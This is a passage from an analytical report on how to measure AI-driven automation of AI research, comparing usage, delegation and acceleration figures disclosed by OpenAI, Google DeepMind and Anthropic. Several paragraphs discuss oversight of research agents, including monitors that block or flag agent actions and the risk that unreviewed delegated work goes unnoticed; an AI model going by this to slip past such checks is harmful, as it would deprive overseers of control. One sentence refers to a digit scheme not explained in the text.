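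Seniority can outweigh autonomy in this index. An engineer's overnight run would have a leverage of 1, a complexity of 5 and an autonomy multiplier of 1.8, which multiply to a weight of 9. A chief executive's strategy conversation with a chatbot would have values of 7, 3.5 and 1, for a weight of 24.5. Each token in the supervised conversation would therefore count 2.7 times as much as one from the unattended agent. That may suit a company that wants to know whether AI is used in its important decisions, but it would measure research automation poorly.

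Rajah and colleagues also convert usage into estimated hours saved, and they cap the share of a person's working time that AI can displace, at 30 hours of a 40-hour week in their example. An engineer whose agents did 200 hours' worth of work in a week would get the same estimate as one whose agents did 30, so the cap would hide the most heavily delegated work. The novelty term is more useful, since it stops a company from raising its score by running the same job repeatedly. It would need care in research, though, because forty training runs that differ in one setting can be a good experiment.

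The paper describes its weights as partly heuristic and tests them only on synthetic users. It recommends the index mainly for comparisons over time under a fixed set of rules, which is also the safest use of any weighted total.

### One number, a threshold or the whole distribution

A laboratory could avoid most arguments about weights by counting only work at or above a chosen autonomy level, which amounts to using weights of 0 and 1. If the threshold is delegated work, the measure in the first example rises by 80%, and Lab Y leads Lab X by 120 units to 50, regardless of the weight anyone would give an inline suggestion. A threshold can also combine autonomy with task size. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without human help complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That figure is a completion rate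 rather than a share of all research, but a threshold could use the same two conditions to select the work it counts.

A threshold is a weak measure because it captures only changes that cross one boundary. A laboratory could go from inline suggestions to agents that do large chunks of work under close direction without changing the count. A small change in how people supervise those agents could then push thousands of jobs over the threshold in a month.

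Publishing the full distribution of work across levels lets readers choose their own threshold or weights. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives part of this distribution for the company's own AI research, using Epoch AI's ratings. Pistillo and colleagues quote the main results for August 2026: Claude "leads" 26% of the work (rating 4), and more than 90% is at or above "AI collaborates" (rating 3). Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. If we take the second figure as exactly 90%, about 64% of the work has rating 3 and 10% has a lower rating. Weights of 0.1 for work rated below 3, 0.4 for rating 3 and 1 for rating 4 would give an index of 53%, while weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 would give 76%. Readers could not work out the underlying shares from either index alone.

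Some comparisons can also be made from the distribution alone, without choosing weights. If the share of work at or above each level beyond the lowest has risen, the average weight must have risen too, for any weights that increase with autonomy. In the first example, delegated work grew from 10% to 18% of AI-assisted and delegated work combined, and chat and delegated work together grew from 40% to 49%, so the average weight rose under any such weights. If one of those shares had risen and the other fallen, the direction of change would depend on the weights, and readers would have reason to be cautious about a single index.

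An index is easy to follow because it gives one trend, and a government can attach a response to a particular value. A company that publishes thirty figures can draw attention to the three that look best, and readers may disagree about what the others mean. But Rajah and colleagues point out that one very active user can raise an average enough to make a whole team look advanced, and they suggest also reporting the median, the share of active users and the share of use that comes from the top tenth. Anthropic's Economic Index keeps autonomy, success, task complexity, skill and purpose as five separate measures. A company that publishes the amount of work at each level can easily add a total with fixed, stated weights.

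Even a complete distribution may not show where the autonomous work is. Suppose a laboratory has ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks of equal size, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people doing or closely directing the rest. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere, so that those two lines run from idea to result with people only supervising. Both cases would give the same distribution and the same weighted total, whatever the weights.

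Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report autonomy levels for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Whether a line is flagged depends on where the company draws its boundary, and a company could avoid the flag by leaving one trivial task to a person. Companies should also report the human time spent on each line, which would be close to zero in such cases.

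## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published figures on how their staff use AI to build AI. OpenAI mainly reports how long its agents run and how often they succeed. DeepMind reports how much AI contributed to changes in its code, and Anthropic grades each type of research work by how much of it the company's model does. The figures cover different groups of staff in different months, and each company chose its own definitions.

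### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 report covers coding agents, so it probably leaves out most inline suggestions and ordinary chat. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked.

eWeek calculates that 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours. That could be one job running unattended day and night, or roughly three agents that a researcher directs closely for an ordinary working day.

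OpenAI followed up in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Nobody can direct every step of four agents for long, so some of the running time is probably delegated work, though a peak may last only a few minutes. Running several agents at once is much rarer elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that just over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

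The two reports also give the value of the agents' work at API prices, the amount an outside customer would have paid for the same use. The October values below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | Mid-August | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |
| Daily value, median researcher | $600 | $2,400 | 4 times |
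| Daily value, 90th percentile | $7,000 | $23,000 | 3.3 times |

A fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But running time grew less than half as much as dollar value. The comparison is rough, because the workdays are an average and the dollar figures are for particular points in the distribution, but an hour of agent time seems to have become considerably more expensive. OpenAI lists shifts to costlier models and changes in how models behave among the possible causes. Willison (2026) similarly guessed that an earlier jump, in late July, could have come from researchers getting access to a new model. If so, the dollar total can double without anyone delegating more.

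### What the agents did, and how often people stepped in

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by the six categories on Epoch AI's task list. In January, research and infrastructure code dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

Tokens are a poor measure of planning. An agent can recommend dropping a line of research in one paragraph, then write thousands of lines of code for its replacement. Planning would be a tiny share of its output even if the researcher followed every recommendation. OpenAI's interviews are better evidence, though anecdotal. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees discussed ideas behind the flagship model GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.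 They also complained about the agents' research judgement.

OpenAI's figures on interventions come closest to separating assisted from delegated work. The company had a model judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the company could establish, which probably favours well-defined jobs, such as fixing a failing test, over open-ended ones.

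The November report used a revised method and a different denominator. It gave the share of all delegated tasks that agents completed without an intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures can't simply replace the September one. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks, the agents succeed at 70, and people step in during 40 of those. People then intervened in 57% of the successful tasks, while agents completed 30% of all tasks unaided. In both statistics, a one-line correction also counts the same as an hour in which the researcher took over.

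Success rates also varied widely by task. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). If a laboratory delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the jobs were monitoring, the same agents would have an overall rate of about 66%. OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated over the period, so better agents may account for only part of the rise.

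Some of the company's other evidence suggests that assisted work can also replace people's labour. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had declined. A researcher who asks an agent why an experiment crashed may still direct every step of the repair, but a colleague no longer has to answer the question. A measure that counted only long unattended jobs would miss this reduction in colleagues' work.

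In the November report's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply a team's output by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have pictured losing their least productive colleagues, so the multiplier is probably a poor measurement. It is still far smaller than the growth in tokens or spending.

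OpenAI is fairly open about the weaknesses of its data. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its usage figures cover most but not all agents. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. In its September report, OpenAI said it expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind the usage figures.

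### Who worked on the code at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main disclosure is in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. One of its two findings on research automation is that some components of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The report supports this with figures on code, including that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. Production code usually means code in finished systems, so the figure may leave out experimental scripts that researchers write, run and discard.

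Two further figures are for whole code changes rather than lines. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the share of changes with heavy AI involvement, which it describes as around 75% of the change. The safety report gives the share of pull requests it attributes to autonomous agents.

| Share of changes | April 2026 | September 2026 |
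|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI involvement | 44% | 91% |
| Attributed to autonomous agents | 7.5% | 11.9% |

DeepMind also reported that about 88% of changes needed a person to steer or contribute. This is almost certainly the remainder after the 11.9% (100% − 11.9% = 88.1%), so it adds no independent evidence that people are involved. The figure also combines changes a person typed by hand, changes a person and an agent worked on together for hours, and changes that needed one extra prompt.

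It is less certain what the percentages are shares of. The News International describes the 88% as a share of all code changes. On that reading, and assuming that every autonomous change also counts as one with heavy AI involvement, 1,000 changes would divide up like this:

| | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Made by autonomous agents | 75 | 119 |
| Heavy AI involvement, with a person steering or contributing | 365 | 791 |
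| Less AI involvement, or none | 560 | 90 |

The volume of AI work at DeepMind roughly doubled in five months, but delegation grew much more slowly. Nine-tenths of the growth in heavily AI-made changes came from work in which a person still took part, and the autonomous share of all heavily AI-made changes fell from 17% to 13%.

If the 7.5% and 11.9% are shares of only the heavily AI-made changes, agents would have made 33 of every 1,000 changes autonomously in April and 108 in September. The September figure is close to the 119 above, but autonomous changes would have more than tripled since April rather than risen by 59%. The all-changes reading seems more likely, given how The News International describes the 88%, but a government watching for rapid growth would want DeepMind to say which denominator it used.

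Neither reading shows whether anyone checked the autonomous changes before they were merged. DeepMind's label helps determine the digits for the steps and the chance to intervene, but not the fourth digit.

### DeepMind's capability index

The safety report's other finding was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". End-to-end means the whole process from an idea to a better model, not just one part such as coding. The evidence is an internal index of model capability, which had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

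A capability index combines many tests because any one test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a good illustration of how this can work. It borrows a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model one point below a test's difficulty should score 27%, a model level with it 50%, and a model one point above it 73%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the scores of many models on many tests, which puts two models on one scale even if they were tested on only some of the same tests.

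A company can plot each new model's capability against its date and check whether the line gets steeper. A straight line is reasonable evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but it doesn't show how much AI helped, because computing power and staff also change over time, and AI could have kept progress steady while new ideas became harder to find. This measure also lags behind the research, since an improvement that agents discover affects it only after the company has trained and tested a model that uses it.

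The same problem applies to Gemini 4 Argon's high score. Attributing it to computing power and organisational investment requires an estimate of how well the model would have done without AI's help, and the index alone doesn't provide one.

According to The News International, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster launches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

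This doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. AI may have contributed a lot to the new models while the overall pace stayed on trend, if research without AI would have slowed. Agents may also have become more useful by the time of the interview, which came later. Faster launches are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release the same year's progress in two large steps or four small ones. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure comparable to the index, so the October report remains the better evidence about pace.

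### What Anthropic's staff said they could delegate

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of its own staff that combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic found that staff used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn how existing code worked, neither of which requires much delegation.

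Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Both figures are rough self-reports, and respondents may have understood "fully delegate" differently. Some might count only tasks whose results they would never check, while others might include tasks that need a quick look.

Claude worked more autonomously over time in the transcripts. It took about 21 actions in a row without human input, up from 10 six months earlier, and human turns per transcript fell by a third, from 6.2 to 4.1. Even 21 actions is far fewer than the 410 tool calls in the invented overnight job. The study covers work in the summer of 2025, so its low delegation figure is a baseline for later changes but weak evidence about Anthropic now.

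By June 2026 Anthropic was emphasising the volume of code. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The title of The Decoder's article puts Claude's share above 90%. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity. In an internal poll described by The State of AI, the median estimate from 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, about quadrupled their output compared with working without AI.

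The report also identifies two places where people still limited the work. Claude was weak at choosing goals, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human code review had become the constraint. A company in that position can speed up by improving its review tools or by reviewing less, and the share of code written by AI would not show which it had done.

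### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's September 2026 index is the most direct attempt by any of the three companies to grade research by autonomy. According to the index, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic published the index with measurements of how well the company oversees agents and how it divides its computing power.

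IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude assigned a rating on Epoch AI's scale. The Rundown AI reports that the final percentages weight each kind of task by the human working time it takes.

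The index doesn't count tokens, and it covers much more than code. It also includes work that people do themselves, which gives it a sensible denominator. But each category gets a single grade, so the index can jump. If a category makes up 5% of working time and its grade goes from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads", the headline figure rises by five points, even if the typical job changed only slightly. With more than 90% of the work already at "AI collaborates" or above, many categories could be close to that boundary.

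Weighting by working time raises a further problem if the weights are the hours people work now. Suppose staff spend 50 hours a week on coding and 50 on other research. Claude then takes the lead on coding, and people need only five hours a week to supervise it. Coding now takes 5 of 55 hours, so the index would show Claude leading 9% of the work. It would show 50% if the weights were the old hours. Anthropic's figure could therefore understate automation considerably, depending on which hours the company used and how quickly they changed.

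The grader is the same model whose work is being graded, or a closely related model. It may credit an agent with most of a task because the agent's summary sounds confident, or credit a person with a decision that Claude had steered. Hand-checked samples, like those used to correct a classifier's count, would help. Ratings by people from outside the company would help more, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems so they can monitor these measurements.

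Laboratories may also have incentives to report high or low figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, points out that Anthropic published the index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown. A high figure supports the case for a slowdown and makes the company look technically advanced, but a laboratory that expected strict regulation might prefer a low one.

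The oversight figures suggest that people see little of the agents' activity. IT之家 reported that in August a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. A second system, which examines actions afterwards, flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection and passed about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, to people. AI therefore already does most of this checking for dangerous behaviour, but the figures don't measure how many code changes engineers read before merging them.

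### Outside checks on Anthropic's account

In its formal safety documents, Anthropic assesses whether Claude's work has sped up AI progress enough to be dangerous, a harder question than how much work Claude does. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tried to separate AI's contribution to recent progress from those of human research and computing power. In its August 2026 risk report, it judged that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

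METR also did its own assessment, with access to a private version of the risk report and other internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That goes beyond the evidence, because faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not extend to research with vaguer goals.

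Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what Anthropic had removed. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's assessment is a better basis for judging the 26% than Anthropic's word alone, but it assesses pace and doesn't confirm the individual grades.

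### Why the figures can't yet be compared

The table lists what each company has disclosed about the inputs to an autonomy-weighted measure. A dash means the disclosures described here do not include that figure.

| Input | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of AI work | Agent running time, tokens, value at API prices | Share of production code | Share of merged code |
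| Work at each autonomy level | – | Autonomous changes and all others | Share that Claude leads; share at "AI collaborates" or above |
| Interventions | Share of tasks with and without one | Included in the 88% | Average per staff session, for 2025 |
| Review depth | – | – | Transcripts that monitors passed to people, but not code review |
| Human-equivalent time | Bands, such as 4 to 8 hours | – | – |
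| Human time spent | Workweeks by research area | – | Used as weights in the index |

OpenAI has the best data on task size and interventions, but doesn't report what share of its total research the delegated tasks make up. DeepMind has a clear count of autonomous changes, but doesn't indicate how much work each one represents. Anthropic has the fullest distribution across levels, but grades kinds of task instead of individual jobs. None of them reports how closely people read agents' code before merging it.

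The most recent headline figures are 12% for DeepMind, 26% for Anthropic and 46% for OpenAI. They do not show that OpenAI has automated the most research, because one laboratory could produce all three numbers in the same month. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes and hands 259 of them to agents as tasks of two to four hours. The agents finish 119 without help, which is 46% of the tasks they received and 12% of all changes. If those 119 changes represent a little over twice as much working time as the average change, they also make up 26% of the laboratory's work.

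## Whether weighting tracks research automation better than volume

Even if all three companies published the same weighted measure, a government would still have to work out whether a rise in it meant that AI was replacing more of the human effort in research (automation) or that AI progress was getting faster (acceleration). A laboratory that replaced half its researchers with agents and kept the same pace would have automated much of its work without accelerating it. Chan and colleagues propose separate metrics for the extent of automation, the rate of progress and oversight, because automation could affect the other two in either direction.

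The evidence also comes from different levels. *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes four of them: the model, the researcher, the laboratory and the economy. It found no public studies of how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory, though METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic has since provided one. Most of the other evidence is about individual software developers, few of whom work on AI.

### What weighting removes from a count

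Raw volume can grow without AI replacing any human effort. Engineers may use cheaper tokens to run jobs they would once have skipped, agents retry failed steps, and newer models may write longer code to do the same thing. Kwa (2026) presents some evidence on code length from METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers. Ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it, and their changes added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce it to about 4.4-fold.

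An autonomy weight alone doesn't correct token counts for verbosity. If a wordier model doubles the tokens in every job, the weighted total doubles too. Human-equivalent time stays the same because the task would still take a person just as long. The autonomy weight removes the part of the work that people still do. Any fair comparison therefore needs at least three series: tokens, unweighted human-equivalent time, and weighted human-equivalent time.

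The 2025 trial shows why the human part matters. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Dubach reports that they took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. Any count of AI use would have recorded a lot of activity on those tasks. With the weight based on human time, a task that takes an hour without AI would have counted as about minus 11 minutes, because people spent 1.19 hours on it with AI. Fixed weights between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so they would have recorded some automation even though AI had added to people's work. The slowdown itself is a historical result, since the trial used tools from the first half of 2025.

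### When assistance speeds up research more

The best argument against weighting concerns acceleration. If AI makes a share *f* of research time *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If a laboratory delegates work that took 10% of its research time to agents, and they do it so fast and so well that people spend no time on it, the formula gives a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 times. If people in a second laboratory direct every step, but AI makes 70% of the work 1.3 times faster, the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.54), or about 1.19 times, which is larger even though the second laboratory delegates nothing.

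| | 10% delegated | 70% assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that involves AI | 10% | 70% |
| Fixed weights: 1 for delegated work, 0.1 for assisted | 10% | 7% |
| Delegated work only | 10% | 0% |
| Share of human hours saved | 10% | 16% |
| Speed-up | 1.11 | 1.19 |

Fixed weights and the count of delegated work both reverse the laboratories' ranking by acceleration, while the raw share ranks them correctly. Fixed weights produce this error whenever assisted work gets less than a seventh of the weight of delegated work.

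The share of hours saved also gives the right order, because if *S* is that share, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 − *S*), which rises as *S* rises. If the purpose is to track acceleration, the objection therefore rules out a measure that treats assistance as nearly worthless, but not a weight based on human time.

Fixed weights still seem to rank the two laboratories correctly on loss of oversight. In the delegating laboratory, a tenth of the research goes on with nobody involved, and an agent's mistake there could go unnoticed for months, while in the other laboratory someone sees every step. The hours-saved measure fails on oversight because it ranks the closely supervised laboratory higher. On automation, the fixed-weight ranking is only partly right, because AI has taken over more whole tasks in the delegating laboratory but has replaced more human effort in the other one.

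### How strict the bottleneck is

The formula assumes that research needs all its parts in fixed proportions. Kwa uses a more general version:

speed-up = [f × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − f)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one part makes up for less of another. The formula also assumes that researchers always divide their time in the most productive way. When σ is 0, it reduces to the bottleneck formula. At higher values, the delegating laboratory does better:

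| σ | 10% delegated | 70% assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

The order reverses at a σ of about 0.41, and the two available estimates fall on either side of this value. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of software developers, estimates σ at 0.25. Kwa argues that it is at least 0.5 for research at Anthropic. With a lower σ, an eightfold rise in code would require engineers to write code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time on it, and Kwa finds both implausible.

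The two estimates measure slightly different things. Demirer and colleagues estimate how far AI's output can replace human effort at each stage of making software, while Kwa's figure concerns code and everything else a researcher does. Kwa's minimum also relies on the eightfold figure. If the true rise is 4.4-fold, a σ of 0.4 passes both of Kwa's tests, since engineers would be coding about 12 times as fast for 18% of their time. The two laboratories would then accelerate by almost the same amount. Nobody can yet say with confidence which would accelerate more, and using a fixed weight means assuming an answer.

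### Code, releases and the type of tool

Demirer and colleagues have the best evidence on how output changes as tools become more autonomous. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, combining public activity with Microsoft's usage data. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption may have been using AI privately.

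The study covers autocomplete (inline suggestions), "sync" agents such as Claude Code, which work alongside the developer, and "async" agents, which take a task and work on it alone. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added sync agents, and 180% with all three. The effects on code and on releases (finished versions of the software) were very different:

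| Tools adopted | Lines of code | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 3.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Sync agents | 8.4 times | 1.2 times |
| All three types together | 17.3 times | 1.3 times |

A government that tracked lines of code would have greatly overestimated AI's effect on finished software. A measure that gave more weight to autonomous work might not have done much better. Async agents did the most autonomous work and raised commits further, but they apparently added little to releases. The separate effects of autocomplete and sync agents on releases already multiply to about 1.3, the same as the figure for all three types of tool together.

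That comparison uses rounded figures, and async agents are new enough that some of their effect may come later. Releases are also a loose measure of output, because a team can put one feature into a release or ten. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The study leaves out most software companies build for internal use, which would include nearly all of an AI laboratory's research code. It also doesn't measure how long people spent on each commit, so it provides evidence about acceleration but little about automation.

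METR tried to measure time directly in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The results implied that AI made work about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who volunteered. The trial worked worst for developers who ran several agents at once, because their time records were unreliable, and an autonomy-weighted measure would give that kind of work the most weight.

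Even accurate figures for time saved would probably overstate the gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. A threefold gain in speed means saving two-thirds of the human-equivalent time. A twofold gain in value suggests that only about half of that time would have gone into equally valuable work. METR attributes the gap to people taking on extra tasks that AI has made quick but that don't matter much. The answers are self-reports, and developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own speed badly, but the gap between speed and value is plausible.

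### An argument for keeping the raw count

Kwa makes a good argument that the quantity of code is more informative than it looks. If extra code were nearly useless, sensible researchers would spend the time AI saved them on something else, and the quantity would rise only modestly. So the quantity reflects how much researchers want code as well as how fast they can produce it, while coding speed reflects only the latter.

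An eightfold rise in code implies a similar increase in research output whatever the value of σ. Assuming that coding took half of research time before AI, Kwa estimates that researchers' output rose by a factor of 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 3.07 if σ is 3. The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to between 1.84 and 2.08 after also correcting for wordiness. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the model.

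A raw count of code can be useful if someone carefully converts it into an estimate of research output, but reading "eight times the code" as "eight times the research" would be badly wrong. The conversion fails if researchers write code because it's fun, or because their managers count it. Companies that publish the count as a sign of progress probably make both the count and the conversion less reliable.

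### Agents in a public research contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Its output is easy to measure. According to METR's April 2026 analysis, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Four of the later records credit an AI agent together with a person.

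Nobody outside those four teams knows how autonomous the agents were. METR couldn't establish how much people directed them, how many failed attempts came before each record, or how much computing power the agents used. Laboratories' figures tend to have the opposite gap, with plenty of data on what agents did but little on how valuable that work was. Researchers can't use the contest to test an autonomy weight until contributors also publish how much human time went into each record.

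METR's analysis provides some evidence on which contributions matter. METR rated each idea by how original and unobvious it was, and none of the agents' four records reached the top half of that scale. But shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold improvement, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones. A measure that counted only original ideas would therefore have missed most of the progress. In one case, switching to a newly released software library made training 30% faster. In another, an agent called Station noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

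### The laboratory with both kinds of figure

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has both a published distribution of autonomy and an outside estimate of its acceleration. About two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that estimate for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

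METR estimates that models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding more unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

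METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses this guess to estimate that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The calculation is roughly that 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.7, so the estimate is at least as uncertain as METR's figures.

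These estimates concern total progress, which also depends on computing power, so researchers themselves must have sped up by more than 1.7 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a useful way to picture this. A fourfold speed-up would be worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each real hour, at everything from coding to meetings, without AI. Estimates of the speed-up needed to double total progress vary widely:

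- Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the effect of faster researchers is their speed-up raised to the power 0.55. Doubling progress then takes a speed-up of about 3.5.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 4 to 9 times at first. Sustaining the faster pace would take more, perhaps 10 times by now, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

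The work that Claude led can't alone account for speed-ups of this size under the bottleneck formula. It made up 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, and even if it had taken people no time, the formula gives a speed-up of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times. Claude collaborated on another 64%, and that work would also have to go about 3.4 times as fast to reach 3.5 overall if the remaining 10% went no faster than before. With that 10% unchanged, the overall speed-up could never exceed 10 times.

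So either collaborative work contributed a great deal to the acceleration, or one of the inputs is wrong. The estimate of acceleration may be too high, or research may be less prone to bottlenecks than the formula assumes. The 26% may also understate how much of the old workload Claude now leads, if Anthropic used the hours people work today as its weights. If collaboration did contribute that much, a threshold that counted only the work Claude led would have missed much of what was speeding up research.

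The timing suggests something similar. METR's faster period starts in October 2025, yet Claude led less than 1% of the research as late as February 2026. Assisted work may explain the faster progress in the early months, though METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The share that Claude led then rose steeply while progress stayed fast, but two rising trends at a single company are weak evidence of a connection.

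### Checkable work on both sides

Agents are improving fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, which could make a weighted measure look better than it is. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in their November 2026 update to METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

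A laboratory's weighted total could therefore rise quickly as agents take on longer checkable jobs, while people choose the direction of the research no faster than before. Capability indices may also favour checkable work. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI capability, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A weighted total and a capability index could so rise together even if delegation did not speed up the rest of research.

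### Weighting by task as well

Highly autonomous work can contribute much less to research than brief assisted work. An agent that watches training runs every night may do hundreds of hours of delegated work a month, most of it uneventful. A researcher who spends ten minutes asking a chat model which of several ideas to pursue adds only ten minutes of assisted work. Any of the weighted measures would give the monitoring far more weight.

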